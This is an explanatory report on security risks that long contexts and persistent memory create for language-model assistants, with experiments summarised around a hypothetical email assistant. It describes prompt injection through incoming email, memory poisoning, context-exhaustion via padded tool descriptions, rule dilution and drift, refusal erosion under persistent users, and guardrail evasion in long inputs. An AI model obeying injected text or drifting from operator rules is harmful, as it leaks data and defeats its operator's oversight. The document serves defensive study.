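# Long inputs and persistent memory as security problems in language model applications

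## How an assistant carries text from one moment to the next

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build applications on these models, including chat assistants, coding agents and tools that read and answer email. Many of these applications now work on one task for hours, and many keep notes about their users between sessions. This is useful, but it also creates new security risks. An assistant can stop following a rule its operator set, act on a stranger's words, or show private details to the wrong person. Most of these failures start with how text reaches the model, a process less like human memory than the word "memory" suggests.

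### What happens at each call

A model keeps nothing between one use and the next. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless". *Keeping track of information*, a University of Cambridge teaching notebook, likewise gives the programmer the job of carrying forward anything the next call needs. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke. Before the model can respond sensibly to "Orange", the program has to send "knock knock", the model's own "Who's there?" and "Orange" in one request.

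The software that does this work is the *harness* (some papers call it a scaffold). It assembles the text, runs tools and stores memory. The *context* is all the text that the model receives when it produces its next output. A typical assistant goes through the following cycle, though the order of the parts differs between products:

1. The harness starts with the *system prompt*, the instructions that the application's operator places at the start of the context. Descriptions of the tools that the model may use go in as well.
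2. It adds items from *persistent memory*, which is text that the harness stores outside the context and puts back into it in later sessions. It may also add documents that a search has turned up.
3. It adds the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool use, and the user's newest message.
4. The model produces an output. If that output is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole text.

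One question from a user can therefore take a dozen calls, each with a slightly longer context. Some services hide this repetition from the programmer. OpenAI, for example, can store the conversation on its servers, so the programmer sends only the newest message and a reference to the last response. OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input on each call, which suggests that the model processes them all again.

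A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this limit covers the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents, tool descriptions and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before it answers.

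### One assistant, from Monday to the following week

Suppose a company, the operator, gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant's system prompt describes its job and includes the sentence "never send email outside the company". This is a *standing rule*, an instruction that stays in force across later turns. Papers also call this a constraint, policy or side constraint. The assistant has tools for searching the mailbox, reading a message and sending one. The sending tool accepts any address, so the rule works only if the model follows it.

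Maria, who works in purchasing, opens a session on Monday and asks whether a delivery of steel has a date yet. The harness sends the system prompt, the tool descriptions and her question to the model. The model generates a request for a mailbox search, and the harness runs the search and adds the three emails it finds to the context. On the next call, the model writes an answer. The context might hold 3,000 tokens at this point, and the rule takes up about ten of them, or one in 300.

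She keeps the same session open. By Thursday it has taken in hundreds of emails, several contracts and every draft she rejected, perhaps 400,000 tokens in all. The rule is still there, unchanged in the same place, but it is now only one part in 40,000 of the text. Four days of other text, much of it about suppliers outside the company, separate it from her latest request. Anthropic warns programmers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

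On Friday the session reaches 500,000 tokens, the length at which the company has set the harness to compact it. *Compaction* replaces older parts of a session with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure in coding agents. When the context fills most of the window, typically 90 to 95 per cent, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. In OpenCode, the open-source harness they studied, the new context consists of the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to carry on.

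It therefore matters where the rule was written. The company wrote it into the system prompt, which a harness like OpenCode restores intact. A rule that arrives as an ordinary message stays in the context only if the summary restates it. If Maria had instead typed the rule herself on Monday morning, the assistant could have been working by Friday afternoon from an excellent summary of the steel order that didn't mention outside addresses.

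Instead of summarizing, a harness can free up context by clearing only old tool results. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can also drop the oldest turns first, in which case a rule from Monday morning would be among the first things removed.

A week later Maria opens a new session, and the old conversation is no longer in the context. The harness sends the system prompt, which contains the company's rule, and a few notes from persistent memory: she buys steel from a certain supplier, she likes short replies, and one order is late. If Maria had only typed the rule in the old conversation, it would apply today only if it had been saved in those notes. The notes also don't show where their contents came from, so a line saying that the supplier's invoices go to a new address reads the same whether Maria said so or an incoming email claimed it.

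A larger context window would not have helped with this last step. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents don't automatically carry over to the next.

### The forms that memory takes

The simplest form of persistent memory is a list of facts about the user. The user can dictate an entry ("remember that I don't work Fridays"), or the model can add one without being asked. Gemini users can type entries into a settings page or ask for them in conversation, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Such lists are short enough for the harness to include in the model's context in every session, whether or not the entries are relevant.

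Past conversations are a second store, far too large to include whole. The harness searches them and adds only the passages that seem relevant to the current request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this search as a separate feature from memory, with its own switch. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can at least see that it took place.

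Agents that write software often use plain files instead. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions, and it opens them as needed rather than loading everything at the start. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also reads instruction files stored beside the user's code. Anthropic supplies a command that checks these files for outdated instructions and for contradictions between files. A file of this kind can hold both facts and standing rules, so anyone who can edit it can change the rules.

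All three forms store text that a person can open and read, as do most of the products discussed here. Lin and colleagues describe research systems that store memory in other forms. One of them, MemT-1.0, keeps its memory in a matrix of numbers that changes as the system runs. An auditor would need evidence of which updates produced a fact in order to correct it.

### Window sizes and memory features in late 2026

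The leading developers all offer context windows of about one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists the same figure for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in ordinary chat. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 2,500 pages by Anthropic's estimate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

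The size of the context window depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 has one million tokens in Claude Code and 500,000 in chat. Haiku 5.5 has one million in chat and 500,000 in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Sonnet 5 has one million in Cowork, but the harness compacts the conversation at 500,000. Someone who tests a model without the product's harness may never see the compaction that the product's users regularly encounter.

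Memory varies more between products than window size does. Anthropic turns it on by default for individual plans. Claude saves a set of topics during the conversation. An older version, which a few organisations still use, writes a summary once every 24 hours. By default, Claude leaves out sensitive matters such as health, religion and politics.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit details and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

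Google's counterpart, Personal Intelligence, entered beta in January 2026. It connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos and other services if the user allows it. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed a million-token window by orders of magnitude. The system therefore selects and condenses pieces of them for the model, which Venkatachary calls "context packing".

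All three products can store the same fact in more than one place, so deleting a conversation may not remove it. Claude's memory entries remain after the conversation they came from is deleted, and OpenAI warns that the same is true of its saved memories. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app.

### One channel for every author

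A language model receives the company's rule, Maria's request and a stranger's email as tokens in a single sequence, and which of them it treats as orders depends on how it interprets the whole. A conventional mail program, by contrast, keeps its settings apart from the messages it displays, so no sentence in an incoming email can change its forwarding rules.

The harness helps the model by labeling the system prompt, the user's turns and the tool results differently, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. This training produces a strong tendency, but not the guarantee that the mail program has. The labels are also coarse, because they record only how text came in. A search of Maria's mailbox can return a note from the managing director and a letter from a swindler under the same label.

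*Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text that the model treats as an instruction in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. In Maria's case, an outsider could email her an ordinary-looking message about an invoice, with instructions for the assistant to forward the whole correspondence elsewhere. Maria doesn't need to open the message. When she asks for a summary of the day's mail, the harness puts the instructions into the context along with everything else. The outsider needs her email address but no password or access to the company's systems.

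That definition does not require malice. If a colleague's email ends with "please pass this on to all our suppliers", meant for a human reader, an assistant that obeys it makes the same mistake. A user who types a trick into the chat to get round the company's rule falls outside the definition, because the user has some authority to instruct the assistant.

Persistent memory can extend the effect of a prompt injection across sessions. An instruction in an email normally matters only while the email is in the context. If the assistant saves part of the email in its notes, that text returns in later sessions labelled as memory. Lin and colleagues argue that the central security question when storing text is whether outside content can enter memory as if the user had endorsed it. They add that existing defences against prompt injection largely work within one session or one search, so they do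 not fully address text that persists beyond both.

### Five failures

The table names the five failures that can follow, each with the email assistant's version of it.

| Failure | Definition | The email assistant's version | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Obedience to a rule falls because of the amount of other text around it, though the rule is still in the context | On Thursday, with 400,000 tokens of mail in the context, the assistant sends a price list to an outside supplier | No |
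| Drift | Behaviour changes because of what earlier turns said, beyond the effect of their length | After a run of approved messages to contractors with company addresses, the assistant writes to one at a private address | No, though a user can steer it on purpose |
| Loss in compaction | The shortened version of the session leaves out a rule | Maria typed the rule on Monday, Friday's summary omits it, and the next message goes outside | No |
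| Memory poisoning | Someone causes the assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions | A stranger's email leads the assistant to note a false address for invoices, which it uses a week later | Yes |
| Leak | Stored or earlier data appears before a person, or in a setting, for which its owner did not intend it | Maria once asked for help with a letter about her medical leave, and the assistant mentions it in a draft to a colleague | No, though an attacker can try to draw the data out |

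An attacker can also exploit failures that can happen without one, for example by sending very long attachments to bury a rule. The distinction still matters for choosing a defence, because a filter that catches hostile emails won't stop a summary from dropping a rule by accident. False notes can also arise without an attacker. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets as a present for a brother, after which Gemini may infer from the receipt that the user is a fan. This is an error of inference rather than memory poisoning, because nobody planted the note, but a wrong note can do the same damage either way.

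Four of the five problems can result in an email to an outside address, and the record of sent mail won't show which one caused it. The context at the time of sending is more informative. If the rule had been in force but was no longer in the context, compaction is the first cause to consider. If the rule was present, the cause may be the volume of text, the content of the earlier conversation, or a note that someone planted. This check can miss a leak entirely. When the assistant writes to Maria's colleague about her medical leave, it follows its rule, because he works for the company.

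## Instructions that are still in view but followed less as the input grows

Suppose that in the record of Maria's Thursday session, the rule against outside email was still in the system prompt, word for word, when the assistant sent a price list to a supplier. Nobody had told the assistant to ignore the rule, and none of the emails contained an argument against it. If the assistant would have refused the same request on Monday, the most likely cause is that the 400,000 tokens of other text added since then had diluted the rule.

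To measure dilution, a tester runs the same request under the same rule with different amounts of other text and compares how often the model breaks the rule. Longer sessions can confound this comparison because they also contain more of the model's own earlier answers, which can cause drift as well.

### Attention as a weighted average

Language models combine information from different parts of the context through attention. To produce the next token, the model computes a score for each token already in the context, which roughly measures how relevant that token is. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. Finally, it uses these weights to average the information held at each token. A token that scores 3 points above another therefore gets $e^3$, or about 20, times its weight.

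Because the weights add up to one, each new token takes a little weight from all the others. Consider a rule of 50 tokens, each scoring 3 points above the rest of the context, and let *n* be the number of other tokens. The rule's share of the weight is

$$\frac{50e^3}{50e^3+n}$$

and since $50e^3$ is about 1,004, the share shrinks quickly:

| Other tokens in the context | Rule's share of the weight |
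|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The rule's score did not change in this example. Its share also depends on how closely the other text resembles the rule or the task. If the 10,000 other tokens are similar enough to cut the rule's lead from 3 points to 2, its share drops from 9% to under 4%.

A trained model need not behave like this single formula. Each of its layers performs the calculation in many "heads", each with its own scores. Training can teach some heads to score rules very highly, and a modest increase in score can offset a large increase in text. For a rule to keep a 33% share while the other text grows fifty-fold, its lead only has to rise from 3 points to about 6.9. Early layers can also copy the gist of a rule into the tokens that follow it, so that later tokens can get it from nearer text. And a 1% weight may be enough if the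 information it carries strongly affects the output. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect dilution, but only experiments can show how much occurs in a given model.

### The earlier work on facts

Researchers first documented the problem with facts rather than instructions. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, places this result at the start of this line of work. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on tasks whose difficulty stayed the same while the input grew, and performance fell with length in every experiment. The models answered questions about a chat history better from the relevant 300 tokens than from the full 113,000. In Chroma's main search test, though, the fact's position in the text made no notable difference, so placement in the middle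 can't fully explain the decline.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether models do worse on longer inputs because the text is harder to search. On mathematics, question answering and coding, models that could retrieve everything relevant still lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance as the input grew. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. If rules behave like evidence, moving a rule next to the request may recover only part of the lost performance.

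### Bullet points and incident numbers

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran the most detailed test of rules, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each trial was a scripted session in which the model helped to debug a web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The investigation then continued until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the model had to write a detailed report on the incident. Gamage checked that report against the rules with simple text matching.

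Gamage ran the sessions in three versions. One had no added text. Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third replaced these with neutral descriptions of roughly the same length, to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content.

Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest contrast between the two kinds of rule:

| Share of Mistral Large 3's reports that obeyed | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
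|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points, nothing added | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No bullet points, tool descriptions added | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| Include the incident number, either arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An operator who monitors responses only by checking for the right incident number would find no errors, even when those same responses violated the prohibition.

The well-known fall from 73% to 33% reflects more than dilution, however. By turn 16 the conversation contained the model's own earlier answers, and any bullet points in them served as examples to copy. For the incident number, earlier answers helped obedience, because each correct one was an example to follow. Gamage acknowledges this problem and leaves it open. The comparison between arms at turn 5 is cleaner. Obedience was 73% with about 2,600 tokens in the context and 50% with about 12,600. By turn 25 both arms were at 20%.

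The results only partly support Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Mistral followed the prohibitions on headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87% of trials at every depth, though its compliance with the prohibition on code blocks fell to 53%. Qwen 3.5 was required to end every response with a fixed tag, but did so in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), a study of formatting rules combined with other tasks, also found that compliance dropped most for instructions that apply at the end of a response. Compliance seems to depend on when a rule has to be applied, as well as on whether it forbids or requires something.

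The models also differed widely. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in two of 363 trials, and Gamage could not establish why. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so there was no decline to measure.

The results with neutral padding are the hardest to explain by simple dilution. The amount of text explained 38% of the harm done by the added tool descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, and the content of the descriptions explained the rest. A formula that counts all the other tokens equally can't produce this result, but one that gives task-like text a score closer to the rule's can. Gamage ran this control only on those two models, so the cause of Mistral's decline remains uncertain.

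There are other reasons not to carry these percentages over to the email assistant:

- All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password", but did not test the latter. Developers train models to protect passwords and don't train them to avoid bullet points, so a security rule may well hold up better.
- The rules arrived in a file that the model read, and not in the system prompt, which models learn to give more weight.
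- Several of the models were old by the time of the trials in spring 2026, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o.

An attacker could still exploit the effect. Many agents load the description of every tool that connected services offer. If an outsider can register tools with one of these services, they can add many plausible descriptions. The harness puts them all into the context, and the model follows the operator's rules less closely. The descriptions contain no hostile instructions, so a filter that looks for such instructions would not flag them. Gamage calls this context-exhaustion injection and notes that it depends on the harness loading every tool. Loading only the tools relevant to the task would mostly prevent the attack.

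### What "safe turn depth" means

Gamage also proposes a number that operators could use to limit sessions. The *safe turn depth* is the turn at which obedience to a rule falls through 50%. Since the trials covered only six depths, the formula draws a straight line between the last depth above 50% and the first one below it:

$$t_k+\frac{C_k-50}{C_k-C_{k+1}}\times(t_{k+1}-t_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the percentage of trials in which the model obeyed at turn $t_k$. Mistral obeyed the bullet-point rule in 53% of trials at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. The formula gives 10 + (3/16) × 3, or about 10.6 turns.

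The term "safe turn depth" is misleading, because the model breaks the rule half the time at that depth. A company that could accept one outside email in a thousand would need a much stricter threshold, and Mistral would already have failed it at turn 5. The estimate is also imprecise, because each depth had only 30 trials, and Gamage's 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns.

The published figure for Qwen, 7.1 turns, also doesn't fit Gamage's definition of the measure, which uses the arm with added tool descriptions. In that arm, Qwen obeyed in only 10% of trials at turn 5 and never came near 50%. The figure matches the arm with nothing added, where obedience fell from 60% at turn 5 to 37% at turn 10.

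The proposed remedy is to send the rules again before the model reaches its safe turn depth, meaning at least every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen. Gamage says in the abstract that this restores obedience, but the paper reports no trial of it. The idealised formula suggests that a second copy does little by itself. Among 100,000 other tokens, two copies of the rule get 2% of the weight instead of 1%. Any substantial benefit would have to come from placing the new copy close to the request or wording it to stand out.

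*Did You Forget What I Asked?* offers some indirect support for this. It made formatting rules more prominent in the prompt, which raised compliance by 13 to 21% when the other task involved long news articles. That gain is useful for formatting, but when a single violation of a rule would do serious harm, the company would do better to make the email tool reject outside addresses, because a check in ordinary software works the same way however long the session has run.

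### Refusals that move in both directions

Operators also rely on restraints that models learn in training, above all the refusal of harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these hold up in long contexts. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts for models with simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the request. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on the subject of the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

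The four models responded differently to random padding after the request. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to roughly 10% according to the abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed less, but jumped near the limit of its context window. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

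A refusal rate can mislead in both directions by itself, so a tester also needs to know whether the model could still have done the task. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as the input grew, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so the added refusals did not mean it had become more careful. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but this did not make it effective at helping criminals, since at 200,000 tokens it scored zero even on the harmless tasks.

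The type of padding also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. On harmful tasks, the model performed best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks. This fits Gamage's finding that tool descriptions did more harm than neutral text of about the same length. It is a problem for agents because their contexts are full of tool descriptions, plans and half-finished requests.

Standing rules are also at a disadvantage because of their position. Padding hurt GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast more when it came after the request than before it, perhaps because the model had to act on an instruction from far back in the text. A system prompt is always in this worse position, since the whole session comes after it.

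### Safety classifiers and the share of evidence

Some companies put a second model, often called a guardrail, before or after the main one to label text as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, found that guardrails also become less reliable as the input grows, so they may not compensate when the main model follows its instructions less. They hid unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations on inputs from 256 to 32,768 words (about 44,000 tokens). On average, the guardrails caught 76% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their accuracy on safe text barely changed, so the typical error was to call an unsafe input safe.

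Here the guardrail's task remains clear, but the evidence it needs makes up a smaller share of the input as the input grows. Chen and colleagues separated the effect of this shrinking share from that of length by filling the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, so the input grew without diluting the evidence. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%.

So of the 51 points lost in the ordinary test, length alone might account for about 18, and the evidence's smaller share of the input for the other 33. This split is rough, because an input made of hundreds of copies of one passage is unlike anything a guardrail normally receives. It's still the best support among these experiments for the idea that the evidence's share of the input matters, and not just the input's total length.

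Chen and colleagues also measured how much attention six guardrails gave the unsafe passage. It fell by a factor of three to five as the input grew 128-fold. Under the idealised formula, a passage that started with a third of the weight would have seen its share fall by a factor of about 85, so real models compensate for much of the added text. Boosting the attention that certain specialised heads gave the passage improved detection by up to 6.4 points, while boosting randomly chosen heads didn't help. Reduced attention is therefore part of the cause, but the gain from restoring it is small compared with the 51-point loss.

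The averages hide large differences between products. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69%, which an operator might accept. WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost nothing, partly because the software that interpreted its outputs could not parse about 40% of them at the longest length.

One simple remedy is for the harness to split the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, run the guardrail on each and reject the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. With the piece size tuned to the length of the input, this raised the average detection score of six guardrails by about 22 points across five tests, but it required extra computation. Two guardrails that already worked well on long inputs gained almost nothing. The method also can't catch a danger that only appears when someone puts several pieces together.

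### When the model has to work out that a rule applies

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied that blind spot in 15 general-purpose models. At each input length, they compared harmful aims stated outright with the same aims left for the model to infer from incomplete information spread across the text. This holds length fixed while varying how much reasoning the model needs to recognize that it should refuse.

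| Share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim left to infer | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the drop occurred before the researchers added any text. The score fell by 45 points when the model had to infer the harmful aim, and by another 13 when the added text went from none to 64,000 tokens. When the harm was obvious, the same 64,000 tokens lowered the score by only 5 points. A model trained to refuse can evidently keep doing so despite a lot of added text if it easily recognises that the request is harmful.

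In the most demanding version of the test, at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b worked out harmless aims correctly every time but avoided fulfilling harmful ones in only 40% of cases, so the models were not simply confused by the scattered information. Extra reasoning before the answer made responses safer. When the researchers raised the larger GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its safe responses at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% to 63%.

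An operator's rule can require the same kind of inference. "Never send email outside the company" is easy to apply when Maria gives the assistant a supplier's address. It is harder when she asks for the document to go to "everyone on the steel project" and the assistant has to work out from an old thread that two of those people are contractors. Fu and colleagues arranged their material to hide harmful aims, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary office work. But a test that uses only obvious violations will probably overestimate how well an assistant follows its rules.

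### Are newer models growing out of it?

Models have become much better at finding information in long inputs. A common test hides eight nearly identical items in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. At one million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. R&D World reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives GPT-6 Astra's scores as 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% from there to a million.

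However, CodingFleet, a vendor's site, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% in the longest range, well below the figure for Opus 4.6. If the two figures are comparable, the later model is worse at this.

A larger context window does not prevent dilution by itself, and it lets more text accumulate before the harness has to compact anything. Better training can help, but good retrieval scores are weak evidence that a model will follow instructions. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models one rule at the start of a conversation and checked whether they followed it at several points up to turn 12. At each point they also made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the rule. In 88.6% of the cases where a model broke the rule, it could still restate it. An assistant that correctly answers "what is our policy on outside email?"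 may therefore still break that policy in its next action.

In the same experiment, the share of answers that satisfied both the rule and the current request barely fell as the conversation grew, which is somewhat encouraging. Averaged over the seven models, it was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash made no errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 62.4% of cases and, going by the published percentages, produced 47 of the 79 failures. But twelve turns is a short conversation, and each model answered only 125 test items, so the result is weak evidence about a session like Maria's.

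A decline over a long session can have causes other than dilution. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how often agents completed tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In ordinary runs, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. With padding, the figure was 33%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The padded runs did worse overall but didn't decline faster, which suggests that the number of dependent steps was the main cause of the decline. Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and each doubling then cut the odds by about half. The study tested competence rather than rule-following, but it gives reason not to treat every long-session problem by cutting text.

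The models released in 2026 probably suffer less from dilution than those of 2024, given how well some of them now follow simple rules and find details in very long inputs. But the experiments don't cover the lengths and rules that matter most here. Gamage's contexts reached about 35,000 tokens and Fu and colleagues stopped at 64,000. Hadeliya and colleagues went to 200,000 and beyond, but they tested models from 2025 and trained refusals. None of these experiments tested whether a current flagship model obeys an operator's security rule when its context also holds 400,000 tokens of ordinary email.

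## Conversations whose history outweighs the instructions

Suppose Maria has two sessions open, each 100,000 tokens long and with the same system prompt, which forbids email outside the company. In one, the assistant has answered questions about steel prices and delivery dates. In the other, it has also sent three messages to a contractor's private email address, because Maria explained each time that he couldn't get into his company account. In both sessions, Maria now asks the assistant to send a price list to a different contractor, also at a private address.

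If the assistant refuses in the neutral session but complies in the other, the difference must come from the content of the earlier turns, since both sessions are equally long. This makes it a case of drift.

Dilution and drift can occur together in a real session, and adding a short session to the comparison shows how much each contributes. As an invented example, suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 2% of short sessions, 5% of long neutral ones and 20% of long ones that contain exceptions. Dilution then accounts for 3 percentage points and drift for 15. An operator with those results would gain little by shortening the session if the three exceptions stayed in it.

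### Swapping out the assistant's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested a close variant of this thought experiment. Five models worked on 627 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, while a simulated user revealed the requirements over several turns. The researchers then replayed the conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In another version, they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply.

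On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the full-length replacement raised it by 0.068. Shortening the history therefore explains almost none of the gain, which came from changing the content of the model's earlier replies.

That content was not always harmful. The average gain across all 2,973 replayed conversations was only 0.027. Tasks that required the model to call functions gained 0.223, but coding tasks lost 0.133, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. On tasks with a pass mark, the swap turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, because when the researchers repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

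Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors in a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The models had to look up a number for each word they received and keep a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, although the number of turns was the same. Larger models were no less susceptible to the errors, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by them.

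Both experiments measured how well models did a task, not whether they obeyed a rule. They show that content can change a model's behaviour even when length is held fixed, but not how much it would affect compliance with a ban on outside email.

### How an exception becomes a habit

Developers first train a language model to predict which text is likely to come next, and text usually continues the way it began. If an assistant has bent a rule three times in a transcript, a fourth time is the more likely continuation. A 2024 Anthropic study found that compliance with harmful requests rises predictably with the number of examples of it in the context.

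The model's earlier replies also act as precedent. Three sent emails, for example, show how the assistant applied the system prompt's general rule to a real case. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that a model can follow precedent even when a different model set it. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund, told them to maximise profit, and sent them messages pressing them to favour low-emission companies instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly.

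The researchers then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally moved further from the goal. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. If a company switches to a better model mid-session, the new model could therefore continue the old one's drift.

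Inertia may explain part of this. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Each condition also had ten runs, and the main takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini history.

Menon and colleagues also checked whether a simpler test could predict drift. They gave each model one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen3-235B did better than every other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted readily after the takeover, so this test is a poor substitute for one with a long history.

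Users can also shift an assistant's behaviour by repeating a premise. If Maria says in six messages that a contractor is "practically staff", the assistant may accept this and treat the contractor's private address as an internal one, even though she never asked it to ignore its rule.

In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as to answer in French or to be joyful. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and had begun to follow its partner's. Dilution doesn't explain why the model adopted its partner's instruction, though it could explain the weaker hold of its own.

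The researchers called the loss "instruction drift", a term that covers both dilution and drift as defined here. They linked it to attention, which they measured in a smaller model with a context window of 4,096 tokens. The system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. That share would have declined smoothly if attention had spread evenly over the growing text. The models tested are far behind those of 2026, so the experiment is now useful mainly for its method.

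### A user who keeps asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest of these tests of safety under pressure. Salmani and Lewis gave three open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

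Each message counts as one level of depth, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 its fifty-first. The runs to depth 11 covered every branch of a tree in which each speaker produced two alternative messages at each turn, and they were repeated with ten random seeds. A full tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large, so the long runs followed 2,500 single conversations for each model and request.

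| Replies classified as safe | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

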